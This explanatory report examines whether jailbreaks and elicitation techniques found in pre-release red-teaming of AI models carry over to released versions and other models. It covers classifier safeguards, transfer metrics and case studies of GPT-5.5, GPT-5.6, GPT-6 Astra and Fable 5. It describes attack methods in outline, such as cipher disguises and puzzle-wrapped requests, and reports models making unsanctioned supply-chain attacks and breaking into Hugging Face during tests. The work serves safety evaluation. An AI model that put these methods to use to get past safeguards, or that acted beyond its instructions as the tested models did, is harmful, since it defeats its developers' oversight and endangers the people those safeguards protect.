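# Whether jailbreaks and elicitation techniques found in pre-release testing of AI models carry over to other models

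## What pre-release testers look for and what transfer means

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, increasingly with help from outsiders such as government institutes, private contractors, and members of the public who earn bounties for finding flaws. Part of the work is red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Another part is measuring how much the model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. Testers work on a test build, which is the model and its safeguards as they stand at that moment. The version released to customers may differ slightly from the test build, and is eventually replaced by a successor.

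An attack or elicitation technique transfers if it works on a target model without being reworked for that model. The source model is the one on which testers first found it. If findings transfer well, a report on one model is also a warning about its successor and perhaps about a competitor's model. If not, each model needs its own test, and old reports soon lose their value.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

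A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about one of its Claude models, sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak only gets the model to answer requests in the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which Anthropic blocks out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak produces a whole class of dangerous behaviours, and the attacker does not have to redesign it for each request. Anthropic judged the Fable 5 jailbreaks known by the end of June 2026 to be minor.

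In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies (2025) describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information from a model, rather than a single toxic remark. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, develop the argument more fully by imagining a person without scientific training who wants a model's help making something like a chemical weapon. That person cannot check the answers, so they have to be reliable. The process has many steps, and general knowledge is not enough to complete them, so the model has to give detailed help with nearly all of them. A universal jailbreak meets all these conditions, in effect turning the model into one with no safeguards.

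OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released that July, adds that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange gets worse work from the model and pays much more for it.

These arguments assume that the attacker needs the model's help at many points. They are weaker where a single answer can do the damage. Anthropic allows for this in its draft severity scale, where a narrow technique can still rate as serious if it uncovers, for example, an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

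Testers also have no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". Sharma and colleagues gave their red-teamers ten forbidden questions and looked for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used eight questions and counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five. A statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore means little unless it includes the threshold used.

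UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines a universal jailbreak as one that works across a range of malicious requests for a given model. OpenAI sometimes uses "transfer" to mean that a jailbreak works across tasks in this way, which can be confusing because a jailbreak can be universal on one model and fail on every other model.

Some jailbreaks that get a model to answer also make its answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions under two attacks that break a request into pieces and disguise the reply. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Other jailbreaks barely reduce performance. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found, compared with 83.6% without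 the jailbreak.

### The safeguards between a request and an answer

Safeguards are all the measures that limit misuse, and a well-defended model has several layers of them. One layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. For biology, OpenAI trains its other safeguards separately from this, so that the safeguards are less likely to miss the same dangerous requests.

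Classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that read its inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. Sharma and colleagues built one that reads the request and can stop it before the model replies, and another that reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off midway. In automated tests on chemical-weapons questions, a model with such classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, while the same model without them refused 14%.

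The pair of classifiers could miss some disguised answers that look innocent without the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had one classifier read the request and answer together. Human attackers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the old one. The new rate is less than half the old one, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities, and the two systems guarded different models.

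A newer type of classifier examines the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing each word. This can take very little extra computation because the model has already done most of the arithmetic. In OpenAI's version, a suspicious pattern pauses the answer while another system checks whether the content is harmful. These patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifier separately for each one. It did so for the two larger GPT-5.6 models but not for the smallest, Luna. An attacker may therefore face different safeguards even on models that one company releases together.

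Account monitoring assesses many requests together. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it, block its requests more strictly or ban it. This makes developing an attack harder, more than using a finished one, because development involves many blocked attempts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes attacks that took so many flagged attempts to develop that an ordinary account would probably have been banned first.

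Whether a user has vetted access determines which of these layers they face. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as both Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is open to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is limited to a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. A model can therefore have more than one released version, and a tester has to say which one they mean.

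UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also includes maintenance safeguards, which keep the other safeguards effective as new jailbreaks appear. They can stop an attack from working even when the model has not changed.

### Bringing out what a model can do

Besides jailbreaks, testing produces elicitation techniques, which are methods that bring out more of a model's ability. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage planning, access to tools such as a command line, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. Another technique is to add a scaffold, which is software that guides the model through a task in steps. According to research that UK AISI cites, techniques like these can improve performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training computation would. UK AISI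 estimated that, in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the success rate on a standard set of software tasks by almost 40% compared with the best model using a minimal scaffold.

A jailbreak changes which requests a model will carry out, while elicitation changes how well it carries them out. Test scores can blur the two because a refusal looks like a failure. On a test of hands-on biological knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65%, or 83.8% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The model's actual ability lies somewhere between those scores, but the scores alone don't show where.

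Testers get around this by using a model that does not refuse. Developers call it "helpful-only", or in OpenAI's case "railfree", and supply it with the surrounding filters turned off. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested one such version of GPT-5.6 Sol and two ordinary pre-release versions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to use such a model, which is that scores from a guarded model can understate how dangerous it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak. Testers can also compare a jailbroken model's answers with those of the unguarded model, which show what a full answer would have contained.

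Jailbreak findings can therefore become outdated sooner than elicitation results. A developer can block a jailbreak overnight with a better classifier, but the classifier doesn't change the model's underlying ability. An elicitation result from a model without safeguards still shows what an attacker would gain from the next jailbreak.

### Who tests, and what they can see

UK AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 leading systems by the end of 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. Developers also hire private red teams. Four of them had access to GPT-5.6 from June 3, 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI published the model's system card. OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 hours of processor time. Bounty schemes bring in more testers.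 Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the classifiers of Sharma and colleagues, for prizes of up to $15,000.

What testers can find depends on the access the developer gives them. Charnock and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to send requests and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. White-box access covers the whole system. Grey-box access falls between the two, but the term is used in different ways. Charnock and colleagues use it for access that includes some of the model's internal numbers and the right to retrain the model on one's own data. OpenAI used it for what it gave UK AISI with GPT-5.6: the reasoning of the system that monitors for harm, the exact wording of the policy, and live classifier verdicts.

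A black-box tester whose attempt is blocked often cannot tell which layer blocked it or how close it came to succeeding, while a grey-box tester can see the verdict and adjust. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers also received classifier scores, notes on known weaknesses, and versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could build an attack on the unprotected version and then adapt it to one defence after another. OpenAI switched off account bans for its own work with UK AISI that year.

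Pre-release testers have privileged access that criminals don't. This access helps testers find an attack, but it may not be needed to run one. How likely an outsider would have been to discover the attack is a separate question from whether it works on the released version.

### Three directions of transfer

The smallest transfer is from the test build to the released version. Much of the system stays the same, but developers fix safeguards during testing and may change the model too. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change so much in that time that the version evaluators tested no longer resembles the released one. Shorter tests reduce that risk, but they also find less.

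Transfer from one version to the next is harder to predict because a developer keeps some safeguards and replaces others. GPT-5.6 came with new classifiers on internal activity for its larger models and an updated version of GPT-5.5's topic classifiers. Its refusal training, measured alone, was slightly worse. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biology requests, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. An old attack may therefore be less likely to get past the classifiers but more likely to get past the refusal training.

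Training, classifiers, written policies and the list of forbidden things can all differ between developers. UK AISI has found systems that answer some malicious requests without a jailbreak. If the target model answers a request when asked plainly, getting the same answer with an attack provides no evidence about whether the attack transfers.

### Prompt, method and know-how

The "attack" that transfers can be an exact prompt, a method, or a tester's know-how. Suppose a bookshop runs a chat assistant that must never reveal the ending of a detective novel, and a tester finds that one particular request for a crossword about one particular novel puts the murderer's name in the grid. The exact prompt is that request, word for word. The method is more general and consists of asking for the secret inside a word puzzle. The know-how is broader still and harder to write down. It includes a suspicion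 that whoever built the filter considered only plain sentences, and a sense of which refusals are firm.

The shop then trains its filter to recognise that one request. The saved prompt fails on the new version, but the tester asks for an anagram and gets the name within a minute, so the method has transferred. A rival shop's assistant refuses puzzles of every kind. Prompt and method both fail there, so the tester tries other forms that the builders may have overlooked. After an hour the assistant names the murderer in a mock seating plan for the dinner in the last chapter, and in this case only the tester's know-how has transferred. A prompt can also transfer alone, as when a customer copies the original request from a website and finds that it works at a third shop, without knowing why.

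A tester who only replayed the saved prompt would have judged both the new version and the rival's assistant safe. Know-how shows in how quickly a tester finds the next attack, which a replay doesn't measure. OpenAI returns to the same red teams because they build up techniques over many launches instead of starting from scratch with each model. Charnock and colleagues see a risk in this accumulated knowledge, because evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry what they have learned about one developer's system to another.

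## How to measure whether an attack transfers

A tester can check whether a saved prompt or a written method transfers, but not whether a tester's know-how does. The comparison between the source and target models is fair only if the tester uses the same attack, tasks and grading on both. The tester has to decide most of this before running anything on the target.

### The procedure

1. Fix the attack. Save the exact prompt or, for a method, the rules or program that turn any request into an attack. Save the settings too, including the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary from run to run.
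2. Choose the forbidden tasks. The rules for both models should forbid every one of them.
3. Run the attack many times on each task, and equally often on the source and the target.
4. Run the same tasks on the target without the attack, again equally often. This gives the baseline.
5. Grade all the answers with the same grader and the same written criteria, without revealing which model produced which answer.

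Researchers often choose unsuitable tasks. One large comparison of jailbreaks used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage rules, yet models complied with 31% to 52% of them without a jailbreak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged only one of the ten requests about political activities to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Almost any attack will seem to transfer if it is tested on tasks like these.

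### Success rate, transfer rate and ratio

Four numbers describe the outcome of a test:

- Attack success rate on the source: α = successful attempts on the source ÷ all attempts on the source
- Transfer rate: η = successful attempts on the target ÷ all attempts on the target
- Transfer ratio: γ = η ÷ α
- Conditional transfer rate: c = tasks on which the attack succeeds on both models ÷ tasks on which it succeeds on the source

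Suppose a tester tries an attack on 100 tasks. It succeeds on 40 tasks against the source model and 30 against the target, with 24 tasks in common. Then α is 40%, η is 30%, γ is 0.75 and c is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%. γ is higher than c because it also counts the six tasks on which the attack worked only against the target. For someone deciding how seriously to take an old report, c is usually more useful, since such reports mostly list attacks that worked.

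These numbers aren't adjusted for the baseline, which is how many tasks the target answers when asked plainly, without the attack. If it answers 10 of the 24 shared tasks that way, excluding those 10 reduces c to 14 ÷ 30, or 47%.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, score each answer from 0 to 1. They keep only the prompts whose average score over ten answers from the source model reaches a threshold, which they vary from 0.5 to 0.9. For each of these prompts, they then take the highest score among ten answers from the target model. With ten attempts, a prompt that works on the target one time in ten would succeed at least once 65% of the time.

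### Reading an average ratio

The symbols α, η and γ come from *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They used 13 kinds of attack to build prompts on four source models, then tried the prompts on three other models. Depending on the attack, the average transfer rate ranged from 3.73% to 43.42%, and the average ratio ranged from 0.14 to 2.62.

A ratio above 1 means that the attack did better on the target than on the model it was built for. This is possible because η includes every prompt built on the source, even those that failed there. Xu and colleagues suggest that prompts that fail on a well-defended source may still get past a weaker target.

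Averaging can also inflate the ratio. The attack with the average ratio of 2.62 succeeded on the targets only 11.42% of the time. Its success rates on the four source models were 49.5%, 37.0%, 15.5% and 2.5%, an average of about 26%, and 11.42 ÷ 26 is only 0.44. The gap most likely comes from the source model with the 2.5% success rate, because dividing by such a small number gives a very large ratio that raises the average. Two other attacks have average ratios above 1, and the same calculation lowers them to about 0.73 and 0.52.

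Evaluators should therefore always report the ratio with the two success rates used to calculate it. An attack that works 2% of the time on the source model and 4% of the time on the target has a ratio of 2, but it poses little threat to either model if the attacker has few attempts. If an attack's success rate falls from 90% on the source to 45% on the target, the ratio is only 0.5, but the attack is still a serious problem for the target.

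### Why one attempt per prompt misleads

Models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. To measure this variation, Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 attack prompts on 20 models, collected ten answers to each prompt from each model, and recorded the gap between the best and worst scores. Most prompts showed no gap. For about a quarter, the gap was 0.75 or more, and for nearly one in five it was the full range from 0 to 1, meaning the same prompt produced both a complete failure and a complete success. Some models still vary their answers when the temperature is set to zero.

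Xu and colleagues found something similar when they generated ten prompts for each of twelve questions. The attack with the highest average success rate was also the least consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

Testing each prompt only once also distorts the conditional transfer rate. Suppose every prompt in a set works 30% of the time on both models. A tester runs each prompt once on the source, keeps those that worked, and runs them once on the target. Only about 30% work there, so most of the prompts seem not to have transferred, even though the two models are equally vulnerable. Running the selected prompts a second time on the source reveals the mistake, because only about 30% work there too.

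More attempts create a different problem if the tester counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each answer independently has a 1% chance of success (p) and the attack gets 392 answers per task (K), the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. These numbers come from a comparison of two attacks on a Llama model. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined that comparison. One attack had a reported success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 answers per task to choose from and the second had one.

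Repeating a harmful request many times without a jailbreak can work nearly as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that was graded a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model reached 88% with about 50 attempts, although that study used a different grader. A fair comparison therefore gives the plain requests as many attempts as the attack.

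Testers have to record results for each task, because they can't work out the best-of-K rate from the average success rate alone. If an attack works 20% of the time on every task, ten attempts per task will solve about 89% of the tasks. If it works 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, the average is still 20%, but ten attempts per task will solve only about 50%.

Both rates are worth reporting. The single-attempt rate is the better guide when failed attempts are risky, for example because monitoring may get the attacker's account banned. The best-of-K rate matters more when an attacker can retry freely, as with a model running on their own computer.

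### What zero successes proves

If an attack's true success rate on the target is p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. When all n do fail, setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence. For n above about 30, this is very close to 3/n.

| Failed attempts, with no success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
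|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

Ten failed attempts are weak evidence that an attack does not transfer. Even after 300 failures, the attack could still work often enough that someone who tried it 100 times would probably succeed at least once.

The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the cases the tester cares about. If a tester makes 30 attempts on each of ten tasks, the 300 attempts still cover only ten tasks. Even if the attack fails on all ten, it could still work on about a quarter of other forbidden tasks. The bound applies only to the version of the attack that the tester fixed, not to reworded versions.

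### Errors in grading

The grader is usually another AI model, and it makes mistakes. Let t be the share of real successes that it recognises and f the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured success rate is then

measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true rate is 50% on two models and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes. On one model it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly passes 16% of failures, while on the other these figures are 90% and 30%. A tester who knows t and f for each model can correct for this:

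true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (t − f)

Measuring transfer requires checking the grader's accuracy on each model separately, by having people grade a sample of that model's answers. A single accuracy figure across all models is not enough because some models answer in ways that confuse graders. For example, researchers have reported that Claude 2.1 has a way of declining requests that looks like compliance.

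The size of the error depends on the grader. Xu and colleagues compared several automated graders with human experts on 300 examples. The success rate from a panel of AI models differed from the human figure by 0.34 percentage points, while the rate from a single model asked for a yes-or-no verdict differed by 11.66 points. The mistakes often came from surface features, such as an agreeable tone at the start of an answer. Angell and colleagues found that weaker graders counted answers as successes merely because the model had not refused, which made transfer look more common than it was.

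Repeated attempts give a lenient grader more chances to record a false success. If the grader wrongly marks 2% of failed attempts as successes and the tester counts the best of 50 attempts at each task, the tester will report a success on 64% of tasks even when the attack never works.

### Ability after the jailbreak

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave a name to the loss of accuracy that some jailbreaks cause. Real harmful answers are hard to check, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, where the right answers are known. They then jailbroke the models and counted how many answers were correct. The loss is

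loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

It ranged from almost nothing to over 90%, depending on the attack.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the test at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks, five sets of science questions and five Claude models. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with the most thinking time, lost 7.7%.

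Much of the difference comes from attacks that disguise the request in a cipher. Weak models often can't decode the cipher, so they can't understand the request. A tester who discards an attack because it produces nonsense on a small source model may therefore miss one that produces good answers on a larger target.

The loss in performance also depends on the task. Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 on a longer agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40%. The strongest attack, which an automated search produced, reduced Opus 4.6's performance on the science questions by only 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful requests past Anthropic's classifier, depending on the model.

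Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe. Their evidence covers only one company's models and harmless questions, and classifiers now block most of the 28 jailbreaks. But the advice doesn't depend on every jailbreak preserving the model's abilities, because an attacker needs only one that does.

### A worked example: GPT-5.6

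In its automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a single measure for whether a jailbreak worked and whether the model could complete the task. The company searched for universal jailbreaks with several automated methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. An attempt counted as a success only if the model solved the task, which could take hundreds of steps with software tools.

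| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, before further mitigations | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after further mitigations | 0% |

With blocking off, the loss of ability is 1 − (83.0 ÷ 83.6), or 0.7%. The 83.6% also shows that the model would do most of these tasks without any jailbreak, so the experiment mainly tests the systems that block harmful work and tests refusal training only a little.

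Turning blocking on reduced the success rate from 83.0% to 10.0%, stopping about 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. We would also need the success rate for plain requests with blocking on to credit the remaining 10.0% to the jailbreak, because if that rate were also 10.0%, the jailbreak would have added nothing.

A 10.0% success rate is more worrying than it looks because the tasks are long. If a task takes 200 steps and the blocking system lets each step through 99% of the time, independently of the others, only 13% of tasks would reach the end. An attack that completes one long task in ten may therefore get past nearly every individual check and score close to 100% in a test of single questions, so success rates from short and long tasks are not comparable.

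The final 0% applies to this one attack after OpenAI had strengthened its defences against it. The 3/n bound also applies, so 0% on 200 tasks, for example, would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 1.5%. That bound would not cover other jailbreaks, and UK AISI found several in its own tests of the model.

### Common errors and their traces

Most errors in transfer tests leave a recognisable pattern in the results.

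| Error | How it shows in the results | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | The attack seems to work on nearly every target, however different the safeguards | Run the same tasks without the attack, equally often |
| Lenient grader | Success rates are high, but few answers are correct or usable | Have people regrade a sample from each model |
| Unequal attempts | The model that received more attempts looks weaker, and the gap shrinks when the numbers are equal | Compare single-attempt rates |
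| Changed target | Results for several unrelated attacks shift on the same day | Repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the test |
| Attack adapted to the target | Success on the target rises during the session, then falls on new tasks | Compare the prompts in the log with the saved attack |

A developer can change a target model or its safeguards without changing the model's name. OpenAI, for example, takes its comparison figures for older models from their recent versions, and warns that these figures may differ slightly from those it published at launch. A tester should therefore record the date and exact model version for each run, and alternate between the source and target models instead of finishing one before starting the other. Then, if a developer updates a classifier halfway through, the tester will have runs on both models from before and after the update.

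Adapting an attack to the target model can be hard to notice because it often looks like routine troubleshooting. A tester sees the saved prompt fail on the target, corrects what seems to be a formatting problem, tries again and succeeds. After a few such corrections, the prompt is a new attack developed on the target, and its success no longer shows that the original attack transfers. The result is still useful because real attackers adapt their attacks too. The report should list it on a separate line next to the result for the unchanged attack, with the number of attempts and hours the adaptation took.

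## Checking a finding against the released version

A jailbreak found on a test build may fail on the released version or work just as well. To find out, a tester has to rerun the saved attack on the version customers use. Before launch, that version often doesn't exist because the developer is still fixing the weaknesses that testers report. Until the attack can be rerun, the best guide is what has changed since the test and how such changes usually affect an attack.

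### What changes between test build and release

Testers receive a checkpoint, a saved state of the model at one point in its training. For GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI one checkpoint representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. When the first refused, CAISI's experts used the second. Their results therefore show what the two checkpoints could do together, which is probably more than a customer could get from the released model.

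Most attack methods probably still work on a slightly later checkpoint, because further training doesn't remove a weakness unless the developer targets it, but an exact prompt is more likely to fail. Changes to refusal training are more likely to stop an attack, and developers sometimes make them in response to test results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. Any jailbreak result from before that adjustment needs to be retested.

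Readers can rarely tell from published scores whether the checkpoint changed. At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 1 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, an account of UK AISI's own results, gives 2 of 10. GPT-5.5's average on expert-level tasks also rose between the two accounts, from 66.7% to 71.4%, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 52.4%, so the tasks had probably not changed. Either a different checkpoint or a few extra runs could explain the rise.

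Changes to classifier settings are the most likely to stop an attack, since a developer can tighten the settings without changing the model. Tighter settings were probably a large part of how OpenAI stopped its best automated attack on GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately hard cases, GPT-5.6's monitoring still missed some, catching 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

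Classifier settings can also loosen after launch. Anthropic accepted that a new classifier for Fable 5 would flag more harmless coding requests, and plans to reduce these false alarms. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI likewise expected its first safeguards to hinder more legitimate work than it ultimately intends. An attack that fails in launch week could therefore work on the same model months later.

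The system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message, is even easier to change. OpenAI keeps GPT-5.6's rules about asking users for confirmation there, partly so it can update them quickly. Changing only the system prompt usually doesn't stop a jailbreak, because many jailbreaks work by getting the model to disregard its instructions. This may be less true of newer models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions in the company's automated tests. However, the attacker in those tests controlled only a single message.

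A released product's features can add protection or leave gaps. SecurityWeek reported that Fable 5 hands requests in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. An answer produced this way shows what the older model can do, and doesn't necessarily mean the tester got past Fable 5's safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a monitor that looks for the model acting outside its user's instructions and can pause its work. The monitor doesn't cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, and on another it can raise an alert for some requests but can't pause them. It targets misbehaviour by the model more than misuse by customers, but its uneven coverage suggests that a test result from one interface may not hold on another.

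The customer's level of access matters even more. OpenAI offers vetted security professionals Daybreak Blue, a version of its service with looser cybersecurity safeguards. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of a software flaw when they came from ordinary users, and 92% when they came through Daybreak Blue.

A finished attack that triggers few alarms often still works despite account monitoring. With Astra, however, monitoring also changes how the model behaves, because OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it judges to be high-risk. After a tester has spent a week attacking Astra from one account, a saved jailbreak may fail there even though it would still work from a new account.

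The tested model differs most from the released version when testers switch off its safeguards. During an internal hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reported that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the test. OpenAI later tested whether the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, and believes they would have. Results from a model without safeguards show what it can do or will try to do, but not what a customer could get from it.

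### GPT-5.5: a fix that UK AISI could not verify

UK AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 before its launch. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given them, including in long exchanges where the model used software tools. It took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify that the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. The Decoder reports the same.

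OpenAI also reports that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from "these campaigns", which were separate campaigns by other outside red-teamers. The claim does not cover UK AISI's jailbreak.

The evidence therefore shows only that the attack worked on at least one pre-release configuration and that OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards. Those changes may have stopped the whole method, only the prompts that UK AISI reported, or neither. OpenAI's account of its own fix deserves some weight, since the company had the attack and good reason to block it. But developers usually test a fix against the examples that prompted it, and an outside tester is more likely to try something slightly different.

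The biological tests of GPT-5.5 show why the whole system needs checking. Persistent expert red-teamers got the model itself to fail, but a classifier identified the most serious of these jailbreaks. In a retest of the model alone, those attacks would still have worked, even though the full launch configuration would have blocked them.

### GPT-5.6: new jailbreaks in every round

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI improved the safeguards. In every round up to launch, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. UK AISI often developed an attack within hours, and the attacks appeared not to lower the model's scores on public tests of offensive cyber skill.

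By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI still expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. A developer can block every reported attack without fixing the underlying weakness, in which case finding the next attack takes a few more hours rather than a few more months.

UK AISI found a new jailbreak in every round, including the last. When the model went on sale, UK AISI had not yet tested the fixes that OpenAI made after that round. More rounds would have solved this problem only if one of them had ended without a new jailbreak.

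Four private red teams tested GPT-5.6 over the same period, and OpenAI reports that it mitigated all of their findings before launch. Its statement about UK AISI's findings is more cautious. That statement is also more informative for judging the released version, because it includes the testers' forecast, and a list of fixed flaws alone doesn't show how many similar ones remain.

### Outside tests of later models

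OpenAI reports a much better outcome for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026. Four private teams looked for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to do things that OpenAI's policies forbid while preserving its ability to do them well. For cybersecurity, OpenAI screened candidate jailbreaks on part of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, and then used the full test to judge how serious they were.

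This is a demanding standard. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used forbidden output on several example requests as a first filter before trying the attack on longer tasks. A jailbreak that produced a few forbidden answers but could not sustain a long attack might have appeared among the GPT-5.6 findings but not Astra's. The absence of qualifying jailbreaks is good news about the most dangerous kind, but someone may still have gotten a forbidden answer.

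OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company put mitigations in place. So the private teams' empty result did not mean there were no jailbreaks to find. In much of this work, OpenAI's staff had the advantage of seeing the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

SecureBio also tested Astra's biological safeguards, using requests it had sorted beforehand into ones the system should refuse and harmless ones it should allow. Astra refused 82.9% of the first group and allowed 95.3% of the second, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Because the set of requests was fixed, this test can't replace a search for jailbreaks, in which the tester keeps changing the attack.

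OpenAI's account of red-teaming Astra's safeguards includes no round by UK AISI like the ones for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. UK AISI did test Astra before release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) describes tests with the cyber classifiers turned off, so that the testers could see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This finding is about the model's behaviour and provides no evidence about whether a customer could get past the classifiers.

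The same caution applies to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, and two weeks later UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the models' ability to break into a realistic company network. UK AISI again disabled the cyber safeguards, and warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. A reader who knows only that a government institute tested the model could easily assume it tested the safeguards too.

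Anthropic's Fable 5 is a better example of an outside check on a changed system. Anthropic replaced some of the model's safeguards before restoring it to service after a suspension. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". UK AISI could not test the changed system in this way with GPT-5.5. But a general verdict reported by the developer is hard to weigh without knowing how many attempts were made, what access the testers had and what counted as success. Red-teaming before the original launch had also not settled whether the safeguards would hold. Shortly after Fable 5 went on sale, SecurityWeek reported an alleged jailbreak, which Anthropic disputed.

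### Does grey-box access exaggerate the danger?

UK AISI and the private teams had grey-box access to GPT-5.6, including live classifier verdicts. For Astra, private testers used a special interface that gave them feedback on blocking decisions at different stages.

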